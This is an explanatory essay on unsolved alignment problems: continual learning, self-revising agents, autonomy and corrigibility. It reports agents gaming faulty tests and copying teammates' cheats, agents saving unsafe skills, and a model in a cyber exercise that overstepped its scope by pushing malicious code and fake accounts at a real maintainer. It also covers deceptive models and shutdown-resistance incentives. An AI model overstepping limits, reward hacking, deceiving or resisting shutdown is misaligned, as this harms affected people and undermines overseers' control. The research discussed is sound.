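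Reflecting on values could turn out well or badly. It has led people to care about animals, but an extreme version of the view that only suffering matters could justify killing everyone. The case that AI systems would systematise their values rests mainly on analogies with human philosophers, and experiments would help show whether models do anything similar. The authors hope that thorough character training would keep reflection from overturning a model's good motives, and that people could read enough of its reasoning to notice if it did. Reflection would matter more in a system that stores its conclusions and uses them later.

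### What determines a mind's effects?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment theory, thinks all these questions depend on a more basic one. Writing as tsvibt (2023), he asked what determines the effects a mind has on the world. He called the question slippery because people who try to answer it tend to answer an easier, similar-sounding one instead.

A mind's parts and surroundings determine its effects, but knowing this doesn't help a designer who wants the mind to have particular effects. It is like being told that a computer does addition somewhere inside the computer. The designer could instead run the mind, see what it does, adjust it and try again. That would work if the designer could check every case, but programmers can't do this even for a short program that sorts lists.

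Benson-Tilsen asks whether a mind contains something, much smaller than the whole, that determines the mind's overall effects. A designer would have to be able to understand and set it, and it would have to last as the mind learns and changes itself. A fixed rule about particular actions might not last, because whatever drives the mind more deeply could override it. He mentions values and intentions as hints that such a thing could exist, but acknowledges that there may be no answer.

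A critic later replied that there is probably no clean general answer. The critic argued that nothing small and simple determines how an embryo develops or how an ecosystem changes, and that minds may be equally untidy. The critic also doubted that designers need a general answer, since programmers can write a program they can prove correct even though they can't check every possible program. Benson-Tilsen answered that embryos and ecosystems are poor comparisons because a mind can aim itself at something. He accepted that designers may not need to understand most kinds of minds.

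The critic's point about programs holds for systems that engineers design piece by piece. But developers train a language model and then examine the result, which is more like checking a program that somebody else wrote. Without a general theory, they would need a training method whose results they could predict, and they currently lack that too.

People also bring up children without a theory of what determines a mind's effects. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, argues that parents and other carers already solve a kind of alignment problem when they raise independent people who mostly share their values but can revise or reject them. This shows that a good result doesn't always require a theory. But children inherit much the same feelings and needs as their parents, and parents can draw on a very long record of how other children turned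 out. AI developers can't assume that a model shares their feelings and needs, and they have only a few years of experience with each new kind of model.

### How far researchers have deferred the problem

Alignment researchers have not set aside the problem of AI systems having bad goals. They have named it, reproduced it in the laboratory and found ways to reduce it. But few of the 29 research agendas that reviewers matched to the problem cover how training produces bad goals.

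Researchers have deferred the problem of predicting which goals training will produce. Langosco and colleagues ended their paper by asking what kinds of substitute goals agents are most likely to learn. Five years later, researchers can give some rules of thumb. Networks tend to pick up whatever feature is easiest to learn, early training has lasting effects, and language models seem to generalise from an act to the kind of character who would do it. Brown and Young can make more precise predictions in a maze, but no theory can predict a large model's goals from a description of its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers can't fully predict or control how their models will behave.

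The difficulty is partly the one that Zhang and colleagues exposed by training networks on random labels. Many different networks can fit the same data, and as long as theorists can't say which of them training will select, they will find it hard to say which goal it will select. Alignment researchers therefore don't deserve all the blame for this gap, and they can't count on closing it by themselves.

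Researchers are mostly explicit about this deferral. Singh, Lewis and Barto said in 2009 that their field had put off the question of where rewards come from, and recent papers on goal misgeneralisation and emergent misalignment regularly admit that nobody can predict the results of training. The deferral is tacit when a developer treats a good score on behavioural tests as evidence that a model has the right goals. In CoinRun, the agent would have seemed to have the right goal in every test with the coin in its usual place. Changing only 2% of the levels fixed the problem, but the researchers had to know to change the coin's position.

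Researchers could test their understanding by making forecasts. Before a training run, they would write down which unintended behaviours they expected and how often each would occur. Afterwards, they would compare their accuracy with that of people who made forecasts knowing only how earlier models had turned out. If the researchers did no better, their explanations of past results would deserve less trust.

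## Learning that continues after release

Even a correct forecast of the goals that training will produce would describe the model only at the end of training. Many AI systems now change after that because they store what they learn while people use them. Continual learning is any learning after release, whether the system stores the result as text or in its weights.

Open-ended learning goes further, although researchers use the term loosely. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 machine learning papers used the term in 2022, and that very few of the papers they examined tried to define it. Some researchers mean an environment that keeps presenting new problems, and others mean an agent that keeps finding new things to learn. Sigaud and colleagues suggest a minimal definition in which a process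 is open-ended if, from time to time and without end, it produces things that an observer considers new, such as skills or goals.

A coding assistant that picks up a team's naming rules is learning continually, but it has nothing left to learn once it knows them. An assistant that kept inventing programming techniques and building new ones from them would be learning open-endedly. Nobody could confirm that its learning was open-ended by watching it for a fixed period, however long.

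### What a test result still covers

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by what they keep from one request to the next. They treat the answer to a request x as a random draw from a probability distribution:

p(answer | z, x)

Here z is the system's state, which includes the conversation so far, any saved notes and the weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so the probability of each answer to a given request stays the same.

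Suppose a company tests a coding assistant before release and finds that it asks permission before deleting files in 99% of trials. If the assistant doesn't change after release, that figure applies to all customers at any time, as long as their requests resemble those in the test.

Suppose the assistant can learn within a session. A programmer works with it all afternoon and keeps telling it to stop asking, and by five o'clock it deletes files without asking. The 99% figure still holds at the start of each session, when the assistant starts fresh. The company knows how the assistant behaves later in a session like this one only if it also tested long conversations with impatient users.

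If the assistant can store memories across sessions, it may save a note that this user doesn't want questions about deletions. A week later it reads the note while working on another project, whose files have no backup. Its weights haven't changed, so the test still applies to the assistant with an empty memory, which the company can restore by erasing the notes. But the test doesn't apply to the assistant the programmer is using. The company could repeat the test with sample notes, though every customer will build up different ones.

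Finally, suppose the company adjusts the weights of the programmer's copy every night, using the day's work as training data. The copy may become careless about other things too, such as overwriting databases, much as the models that Jan Betley's team trained on insecure code misbehaved in other ways. Even test results unrelated to files are then in doubt. Many would probably still hold, but the company can't tell which ones without testing again. It could go back to the original weights, but it would lose everything the copy had learned.

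### Where developers assume that nothing changes

Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that many alignment techniques rely on fixed weights, meaning that the model people use is the same one developers tested before release.

Evaluations depend most directly on a model's behavior staying the same after release. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers test the version they are about to release, along with variants such as one without its safety training, and treat the results as a guide to how the model will behave in use. Companies publish many of these results alongside the model in a document called a system card. A customer can rely on those figures six months later only if the system still behaves as it did on release day.

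The assumption is less obvious in preference training. In a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan gave preference training as an example of a technique that assumes a single, static base model. Developers finish this training before release, so the result depends on how the model understands the world at that point. Knoche worries that a model that has learned to refuse a certain harmful request may no longer recognise it as one to refuse if later learning changes what the model counts as harm or deception.

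At present, developers also decide what a model learns last and can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. If a model learned on the job, its most recent learning would come from that work. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Removing dangerous information from pretraining data would also be less effective, because the model could learn it after release.

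### Updating a model that passed its tests

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, examines black-box tests, in which testers see only a model's answers. It proves that passing a fixed set of these tests guarantees nothing about how the model will behave after an update, whatever data the update uses. The tests can't distinguish a model that would stay aligned from one in which a single harmless update would set off hidden misbehaviour. In the paper's experiments, language models passed the standard black-box tests but became severely misaligned after one harmless update, and larger models could hide more misbehaviour.

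This result shows that such a model can exist. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces one, and developers may never create one by accident. But it does mean that passing tests doesn't guarantee a model is safe to update. To support the claim that it is, a company would have to test the model again after the update or find evidence in its weights.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

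Systems in use today mostly learn without changing their weights. A self-evolving agent, for instance, can revise the files around the model, such as its standing instructions, memory and saved procedures (skills). In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested such agents using three recent models. Each acted as personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to the user's e-mails, calendars, health records and bank details. The agents did a series of ordinary tasks, received feedback and revised one kind of file. The researchers then stopped the revisions and set new tasks in which the earlier lessons might not apply. They compared each agent with a copy that had never revised its files.

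The agents that had revised their files failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the unrevised copies failed none. That contrast exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had used an automated search to find tests that only the revised agents would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the revised agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unrevised ones 833 times (24%). Even this gap may overstate the effect, since the search favored tasks that would produce it. Self-revision seems to have made an existing problem somewhat worse.

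Self-revision also made the agents more useful. They completed 47% of the 720 test tasks, compared with 36% for the unrevised copies, so companies have a good reason to allow it. Many of the failures came from agents applying a sensible lesson too widely. One agent wrote itself a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Agents that revised their tools and skills failed more often (56%) than those that revised their instructions (39%) or memory (37%).

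Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether an agent's harmful habits outlast the session in which it learned them. They alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones, cleared the session but kept the saved skills, and then gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures. In 15 of them, the agent repeated the harm in the new session although nobody asked for it. The other six show that saving an unsafe procedure doesn't always lead to harmful behaviour.

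Small losses could also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, considers an agent that becomes 1% less compliant with safety rules at each revision. After 50 revisions the total loss would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A check that allowed a 1% drop each time would never raise an alarm. This is arithmetic rather than a measurement, and it assumes every revision makes the agent worse, though in practice some would probably make it safer.

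### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with labels showing which the system had accepted. All the models had fixed weights. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

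| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem for a fresh agent, with notes from one that saw an accepted cheat | 39% |

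Only 7% of this model's agents cheated when they worked alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested the agents only one at a time would therefore have missed most of the problem. Models differed a great deal, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

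Most of the effect also disappeared when the conversation ended. A fresh agent that received only notes cheated 39% of the time, barely more than the 32% in the comparison group. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would do lasting damage if it entered a shared memory or the training data for a later model. Every problem contained the same kind of trap, so the experiments don't show how often a first cheat would occur in ordinary work.

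*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the more specific worry that an agent that wanted long-term influence would have a motive to pass its aims on to later agents through shared memory, so those aims might spread better than others. Vaid's results can be explained without such a motive. The agents often said they copied code because it was labeled "accepted", and they could also see working code in the record.

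### Testing how a system changes

Nobody can retest every customer's copy after every change, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system changes over time. Before release, testers would put many copies through long stretches of simulated work and measure each one's abilities and behaviour at intervals. They would then train a program on these histories to predict how a particular copy will change.

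This may not work, because small differences between two copies' experiences might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. Copies might also settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, including some that the simulations never reach. Testers could discover either problem from a few bad cases, but no number of good cases would rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues would like developers to avoid these problems by choosing learning methods that, for example, make copies with different histories grow more alike, or stop a copy from learning beyond the point where predictions are reliable.

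### Byrnes on open-ended learning

The agents in these experiments learned fairly small things. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, considers an AI system that could go on making discoveries without human help. The title refers to the sudden jump in ability that worries Nate Soares. Byrnes thinks that science and technology advance through a combination of three processes:

- generation, which produces new ideas;
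- selection, which separates good ideas from bad ones, by experiment or by judging whether they make sense;
- open-ended accumulation, which builds further ideas on the ones that survive.

With these, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years, using much the same brains throughout. In Byrnes's view, the AI models available in January 2025 didn't have the full combination to any significant degree. They could accumulate ideas only within a conversation, or when developers trained them, largely on what people already knew. Developers could align such models fairly well by having them imitate good answers and by rewarding answers that people approved of. Byrnes expects this to become much harder once a system has all three processes. The argument runs as follows:

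1. The system keeps creating situations that its designers didn't foresee, because it invents new technologies and finds new ways to act.
2. Its abilities carry over to these situations, because reality corrects its mistakes. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and bad plans fail.
3. Nothing corrects a bad goal in the same way.
4. Its behaviour can therefore move away from what the designers wanted while it becomes more capable.

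Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. Ev gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, checks that they do well in the Africa of the time, and leaves. Ev returns today to find ice cream, contraception, video games and drugs that suppress the appetite. People still have the same drives, but they have built a world in which those drives lead to different behaviour. In the coin game, the researchers had to move the coin to expose the wrong goal, whereas here the humans changed their environment themselves.

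One objection is that Ev did rather well, since people still have children and haven't died out. Byrnes answers that whether Ev did well depends on exactly what Ev wanted, but that Ev would be surprised either way.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human abilities took off because culture suddenly let each generation keep what the last one had learned. Pope says AI developers have no untapped resource of that size, so AI progress should be more gradual. In a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Pope also expects alignment techniques to keep working through most jumps in ability, and points out that researchers can already run experiments on the likely causes of such jumps. Byrnes replies that the human change was not a single event,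 and that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, the next surprise would be even bigger.

Other optimists argue that it is easier to learn what people want than how to achieve it. For example, nearly everyone opposes making a super-plague, though few people know how to make one. A system that had learned such preferences could apply them to its own discoveries and ask when it was unsure. Byrnes accepts that this would help if the system remained motivated to respect people's preferences as it developed new ideas. He is undecided on whether it would, and thinks this may depend on how developers build the system.

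Developers can also watch a system as it works and stop or retrain it, rather than leaving it alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes calls this an important point but doubts that people will stay closely involved, because a system that can make discoveries by itself is worth much more if nobody has to approve each step.

Byrnes makes a strong case that tests before release can't cover situations that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. The case that alignment would fail is weaker, because its main example is a single species whose imaginary designer could not look inside a mind or correct it later. It is also unclear which systems the argument applies to. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Byrnes as believing that open-ended learning of this kind is "simply impossible in LLMs", and that it would in any case require continual changes to the weights. Yet agents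 with saved skills already do a modest version of all three processes by trying out procedures, keeping some and reusing them in later work. How far they could get with fixed weights is an open question.

### What lasting memory could do for alignment

Memory could also make alignment easier. If an agent stores what it learns as ordinary text, people can read it and delete the parts they don't like. Such checks would catch some problems better than others. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning before the model acted. The monitor stopped about 90% of harmful outputs from agents that had revised their memory or instructions, but only 55% from agents that had revised their tools, where the fault could lie in the tool's code.

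Developers could also correct a mistake soon after they saw it by teaching the system how to handle that kind of situation, instead of just adding a line to its instructions, as they often do now. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this approach, but adds that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well. An agent that remembered last month's work could also explain its decisions better, provided it was honest.

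Good behaviour can also spread between agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, the record contained a single cheat with no label, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the group chat reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But the warning had to come early. In another experiment, once the system had labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

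### Whether the deferral is ending

Memory that lasts across sessions is now a standard feature of ChatGPT and Claude, and coding agents load files of saved instructions and skills at the start of each session. Learning by updating the weights is much less advanced. In early 2026 Knoche wrote that no leading model could do it after release, and later that year Pacchiardi and colleagues still described it as a research topic. Knoche considers Google's Titans, which has a memory module that updates its own weights as it reads, one of the most promising designs. The largest version in the original experiments had 760 million weights, about a hundredth as many as Llama 2. Cost is another obstacle, because companies save money by serving many customers at once from the same weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects that if companies build agents whose weights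 can change without limit, they will probably keep them mostly for internal use.

The frozen-weights assumption was therefore close to true for most of the period in which alignment researchers developed their current methods. They had little reason to state it, and setting aside the question of what happens when it fails did little harm. Still, they were putting off that question without saying so. Their methods depended on the assumption, and the surveys of safety research suggest that few people worked on what would replace it.

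Setting aside the problem of learning after release became harder to defend once companies added lasting memory to their systems. The weights stayed the same, so the assumption that a system doesn't change after release still looked true, but customers were no longer using quite the system that the company had tested.

Researchers have begun to state this assumption openly, including Chan, Knoche and Pacchiardi's group, who all explain why it may fail. Of the 34 works that Das and colleagues cite, 23 are dated 2026. They include a paper at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, on how self-evolving agents go wrong, and one at ICML arguing that safety work must come before the release of open-ended agents. These citations are only a rough measure of how much new work there is, because papers on a new topic always cite recent sources and some of the 2026 dates belong to revised versions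 of older papers. Still, *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, SEABench and the studies by Mao's team and Vaid also appeared in 2026.

Researchers are no longer tacitly setting this problem aside, although it remains unsolved. They are already testing how stored memory affects an agent's behaviour. They are beginning to defer the question of changing weights explicitly, and the obvious time to return to it is before a company releases a model whose weights keep changing as it learns. It would be a good sign that companies had dropped the assumption that agents stay the same after release if system cards reported how an agent behaves after months of use, with its accumulated memories, alongside the pre-release results.

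## Autonomy: acting alone and choosing one's own goals

A system that learns on the job is worth more to its owner if it can also do the job unsupervised. People call such a system autonomous, a word they use in two senses. Operational autonomy is acting for long stretches without human supervision, while goal-setting autonomy is choosing or revising one's own goals. A pilot who flies a cargo plane alone across the Atlantic has a lot of operational autonomy, but somebody else chose the destination. A teenager who picks a career while living with watchful parents has goal-setting autonomy but little operational autonomy.

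AI researchers mostly test whether models can act alone. The review by Arb Research lists 13 papers from 2025 on evaluating autonomy, which it defines as acting autonomously to complete long, complex tasks. It has no category for testing whether a model chooses its own goals. The seven papers it lists on scheming come closest, since a scheming model secretly pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

### How long a task models can finish

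METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them a large set of mostly software tasks that people have also done. It measures the difficulty of each task by how long people took. In the standard version of the method, a model's chance of success depends on that time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, about 80% for a seven-hour task and 96% for a one-hour task.

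*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The paper also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times as long after a year.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. Individual estimates can also be very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude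 Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

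Models also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that METR's results imply, at 80% reliability, with data from inside two companies. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam had to convert scores from a different index of ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but only an enormous conversion error could explain the whole gap.

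Models are even weaker at judging what is worth doing. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models were rated "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing an evaluation is closer to setting goals than debugging a program is, although METR still chose the purpose and the standard.

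A horizon of 27 hours refers to the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model works alone. It measures whether an agent finishes the task, and an agent can do damage along the way, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone.

### Agents that went too far

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, a common cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project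 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

The model was apparently still pursuing the protected data rather than a new goal, but it used means that nobody had approved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

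Claude models had also entered outside organisations' systems in four earlier tests. The testers had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. A rate based on all those transcripts would understate how often models do this when they can, because the first scan flagged only 9.2 million for possible internet access. In the rest, the model probably had no chance to reach a real system.

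OpenAI had a different kind of failure in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release because its tests had caught problems with the model. Users were expecting a model that needed less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

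### The off-switch game

Alignment researchers had worried for years about agents that don't check back with people. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A corrigible system lacks this tendency and lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues considered compensating an agent so that it would expect the same score whether or not people pressed the off switch. This removes the agent's reason to stop people from pressing the switch, but doesn't give it a reason to keep the switch working.

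Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley suggested another approach soon afterwards, the off-switch game. In the game, a machine's goal is to do what its human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. The human knows which case it is, and vetoes the action if it is bad. On average:

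act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

let the human decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Because the machine is uncertain, it has a reason to ask humans and does better by letting them control the off switch, so nobody has to force it to.

That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. Suppose also that the human makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, vetoing good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Letting the human decide in the example above is then worth 8 − 12e, so asking stops being worthwhile once the human is wrong more than a third of the time. The table repeats the calculation for more confident machines.

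| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking, so it will go ahead if asking has any downside, such as the risk of a mistaken veto. This is true even if its certainty is unjustified. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 often concluded on bad grounds that its targets were simulated. An agent that became falsely certain in this way would lose its reason to ask when it most needed to.

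The philosopher Sven Neth raised a more general objection in 2025. The game relies on free information never making a decision worse on average. This holds for an agent that maximises expected value, but an agent with a different decision rule, such as giving extra weight to bad outcomes, may prefer not to learn. Neth adds that even a machine that values learning might not learn what the human actually prefers, because it sees only whether the human presses the switch, and people can press it by mistake or because someone has misled them.

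Neth's objection applies to machines that don't reason as the machine in the game does. That machine is also assumed to have only one aim, which is to further the human's aims. If it instead gained 10 whenever the action went ahead, whatever the human thought of it, acting would be worth 10 to the machine and asking only 8, because the human would stop the action a fifth of the time. The machine would then have a motive to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated their assumption openly, and their result is correct under it. But they left open how to build a machine with no other aims, which depends on how training forms goals, and how to keep it from acquiring others later.

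### Minai: general intelligence needs its own goals

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks that nobody can build a generally intelligent machine without aims of its own. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, separates two sets of attributes. Safety attributes include obedience, honesty and transparency. Performance attributes include creativity, lifelong learning, autonomy and the motivation to pursue goals that the agent generates itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

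1. No person can specify a goal so completely that it rules out every harmful way of reaching it.
2. The world keeps producing situations that nobody planned for, so the agent must invent its own subgoals and methods as it goes along.
3. To do this well, even a robot waiter or an attendant in a nursing home needs all the performance attributes.
4. The same attributes let an agent deceive, disobey and cause harm, and continued learning can erase the "factory settings" for good behaviour.

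He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and that developers should aim for bounded alignment. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for decisions that are good enough.

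Minai would pursue this by teaching values in stages from the start of training, as children learn them, instead of adding them to a finished model. Pretraining experiments by Cameron Tice and colleagues give this some support, since adding documents about well-behaved AI had effects that survived later fine-tuning. Minai would also make machines more like animals, so that people could understand their motives.

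Part of the conclusion follows from his definition. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, so a machine that could do any job for someone else but wanted nothing for itself wouldn't count as generally intelligent. He also moves too quickly from choosing subgoals to having goals of one's own. A robot waiter that sees spilled soup has to decide to fetch a cloth, but it can do so purely to serve the customers. Models that finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day, without anything obviously like hunger or ambition, are evidence that a system can be quite capable without all the attributes on his list. The incidents of 2026 do support his more modest point that freedom to choose subgoals brings danger.

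Bounded alignment may also be too weak a standard for machines that people can copy. If a million agents each take 100 actions a day and 99.99% of those actions are acceptable, the agents still take 10,000 unacceptable actions a day. Most human misconduct does limited damage because one person has limited power. Minai accepts that machines may exceed those limits, and that people might then be no better at constraining them than chimpanzees are at constraining people. He also regards self-preservation as a basic drive of any generally intelligent agent, and a machine that valued its own survival would have a direct reason to resist being switched off in the off-switch game.

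### Bengio: build systems that don't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues drew the opposite lesson in 2025. They argued that if capable agents are dangerous because they have goals, developers could build a system, which they call Scientist AI, that understands the world but doesn't try to change it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities, so when several theories fit the data, the system would consider all of them instead of committing to one. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

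A Scientist AI could help people plan experiments. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. This would let people benefit from agents without having to trust their goals.

One objection is that such a system may be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out each answer, and feed the results back. The combination would pursue the goal even if the question-answering system had no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues can reply that this agent's goal came from a person and not from an accident of training, which is an improvement. But a person could still give it a bad goal, so the system would need restrictions on its use.

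A guardrail also has to be very accurate. If it allowed every action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day could still cause nearly one serious harm a day on average. An agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimated, much as attackers search for images that a classifier mislabels.

The greatest difficulty for Scientist AI is probably commercial. Companies buy agents because they want work done, and a developer that sold only answers would leave that market to its competitors. This is a reason to doubt that the design would replace agents, but not that it would work technically.

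### Anthropic: hope that the model agrees

Anthropic sells agents, and it wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its core values on reflection. Anthropic reasons that a model that merely obeys rules might drop them under pressure or generalise from them badly, while values the model accepts as its own could hold up better.

In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to escape correction. This applies even if Claude is confident that resisting would be right, because people can't yet tell whether to trust that confidence. In the off-switch game, a machine that confident has no reason to defer, so Anthropic is trying to supply one through training.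 It regards good values and acceptance of oversight as insurance for each other, in case training produces only one, and it expects to allow Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution that it hopes Claude will endorse. It acknowledges this problem in the constitution and doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the values are right. Children's agreement with their parents' values is weak evidence for a similar reason, but children grow up among other adults with different views and can compare those views with their parents'.

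The two parts of the plan may also conflict. A model that examined its values might conclude that accepting correction was wrong in some situation. If it accepted correction anyway, its reflection would not be governing its behaviour in that situation, and if it resisted, the priority on oversight would have failed as insurance. Anthropic answers that a good agent in Claude's position would see why people need to be able to rely on it. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if the model continues to accept it, and nobody can predict the model's later reasoning.

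Endorsing values may also have little effect on what a model does. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A better test of Anthropic's hope would measure how models behave after long reflection, in tasks where following their stated values puts them at a disadvantage.

### Which kind of autonomy researchers have deferred

Researchers are actively working on operational autonomy, though nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably stay within its task. METR measures operational autonomy regularly, AISI publicly investigated its own accident, and OpenAI withheld a model partly because it exceeded its instructions.

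Researchers have largely deferred the study of goal-setting autonomy. Companies sell agents for ever longer tasks and depend on them to keep accepting people's goals and corrections, but hardly anyone tests whether an agent would revise its main goal after months of work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defer the problem explicitly by stating their assumption, and Anthropic does so by describing its plan as a hope. The deferral is tacit when people use "autonomy" to mean both acting alone and choosing one's own goals, much as Philip Agre's colleagues used "planning" in two senses at once. A reader may then think a chart of time horizons covers the whole subject.

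There is some excuse for this so far, because in the incidents of 2026 agents used forbidden means to reach goals that people had set, and there is no clear evidence that they had chosen new goals. But agents choose more of their own subgoals in longer tasks, and an agent that stores what it learns can carry a subgoal into later work where it no longer serves anyone's purpose. Researchers could look for this now by giving agents months of simulated work, ending the original assignment, and recording what they continue to pursue.

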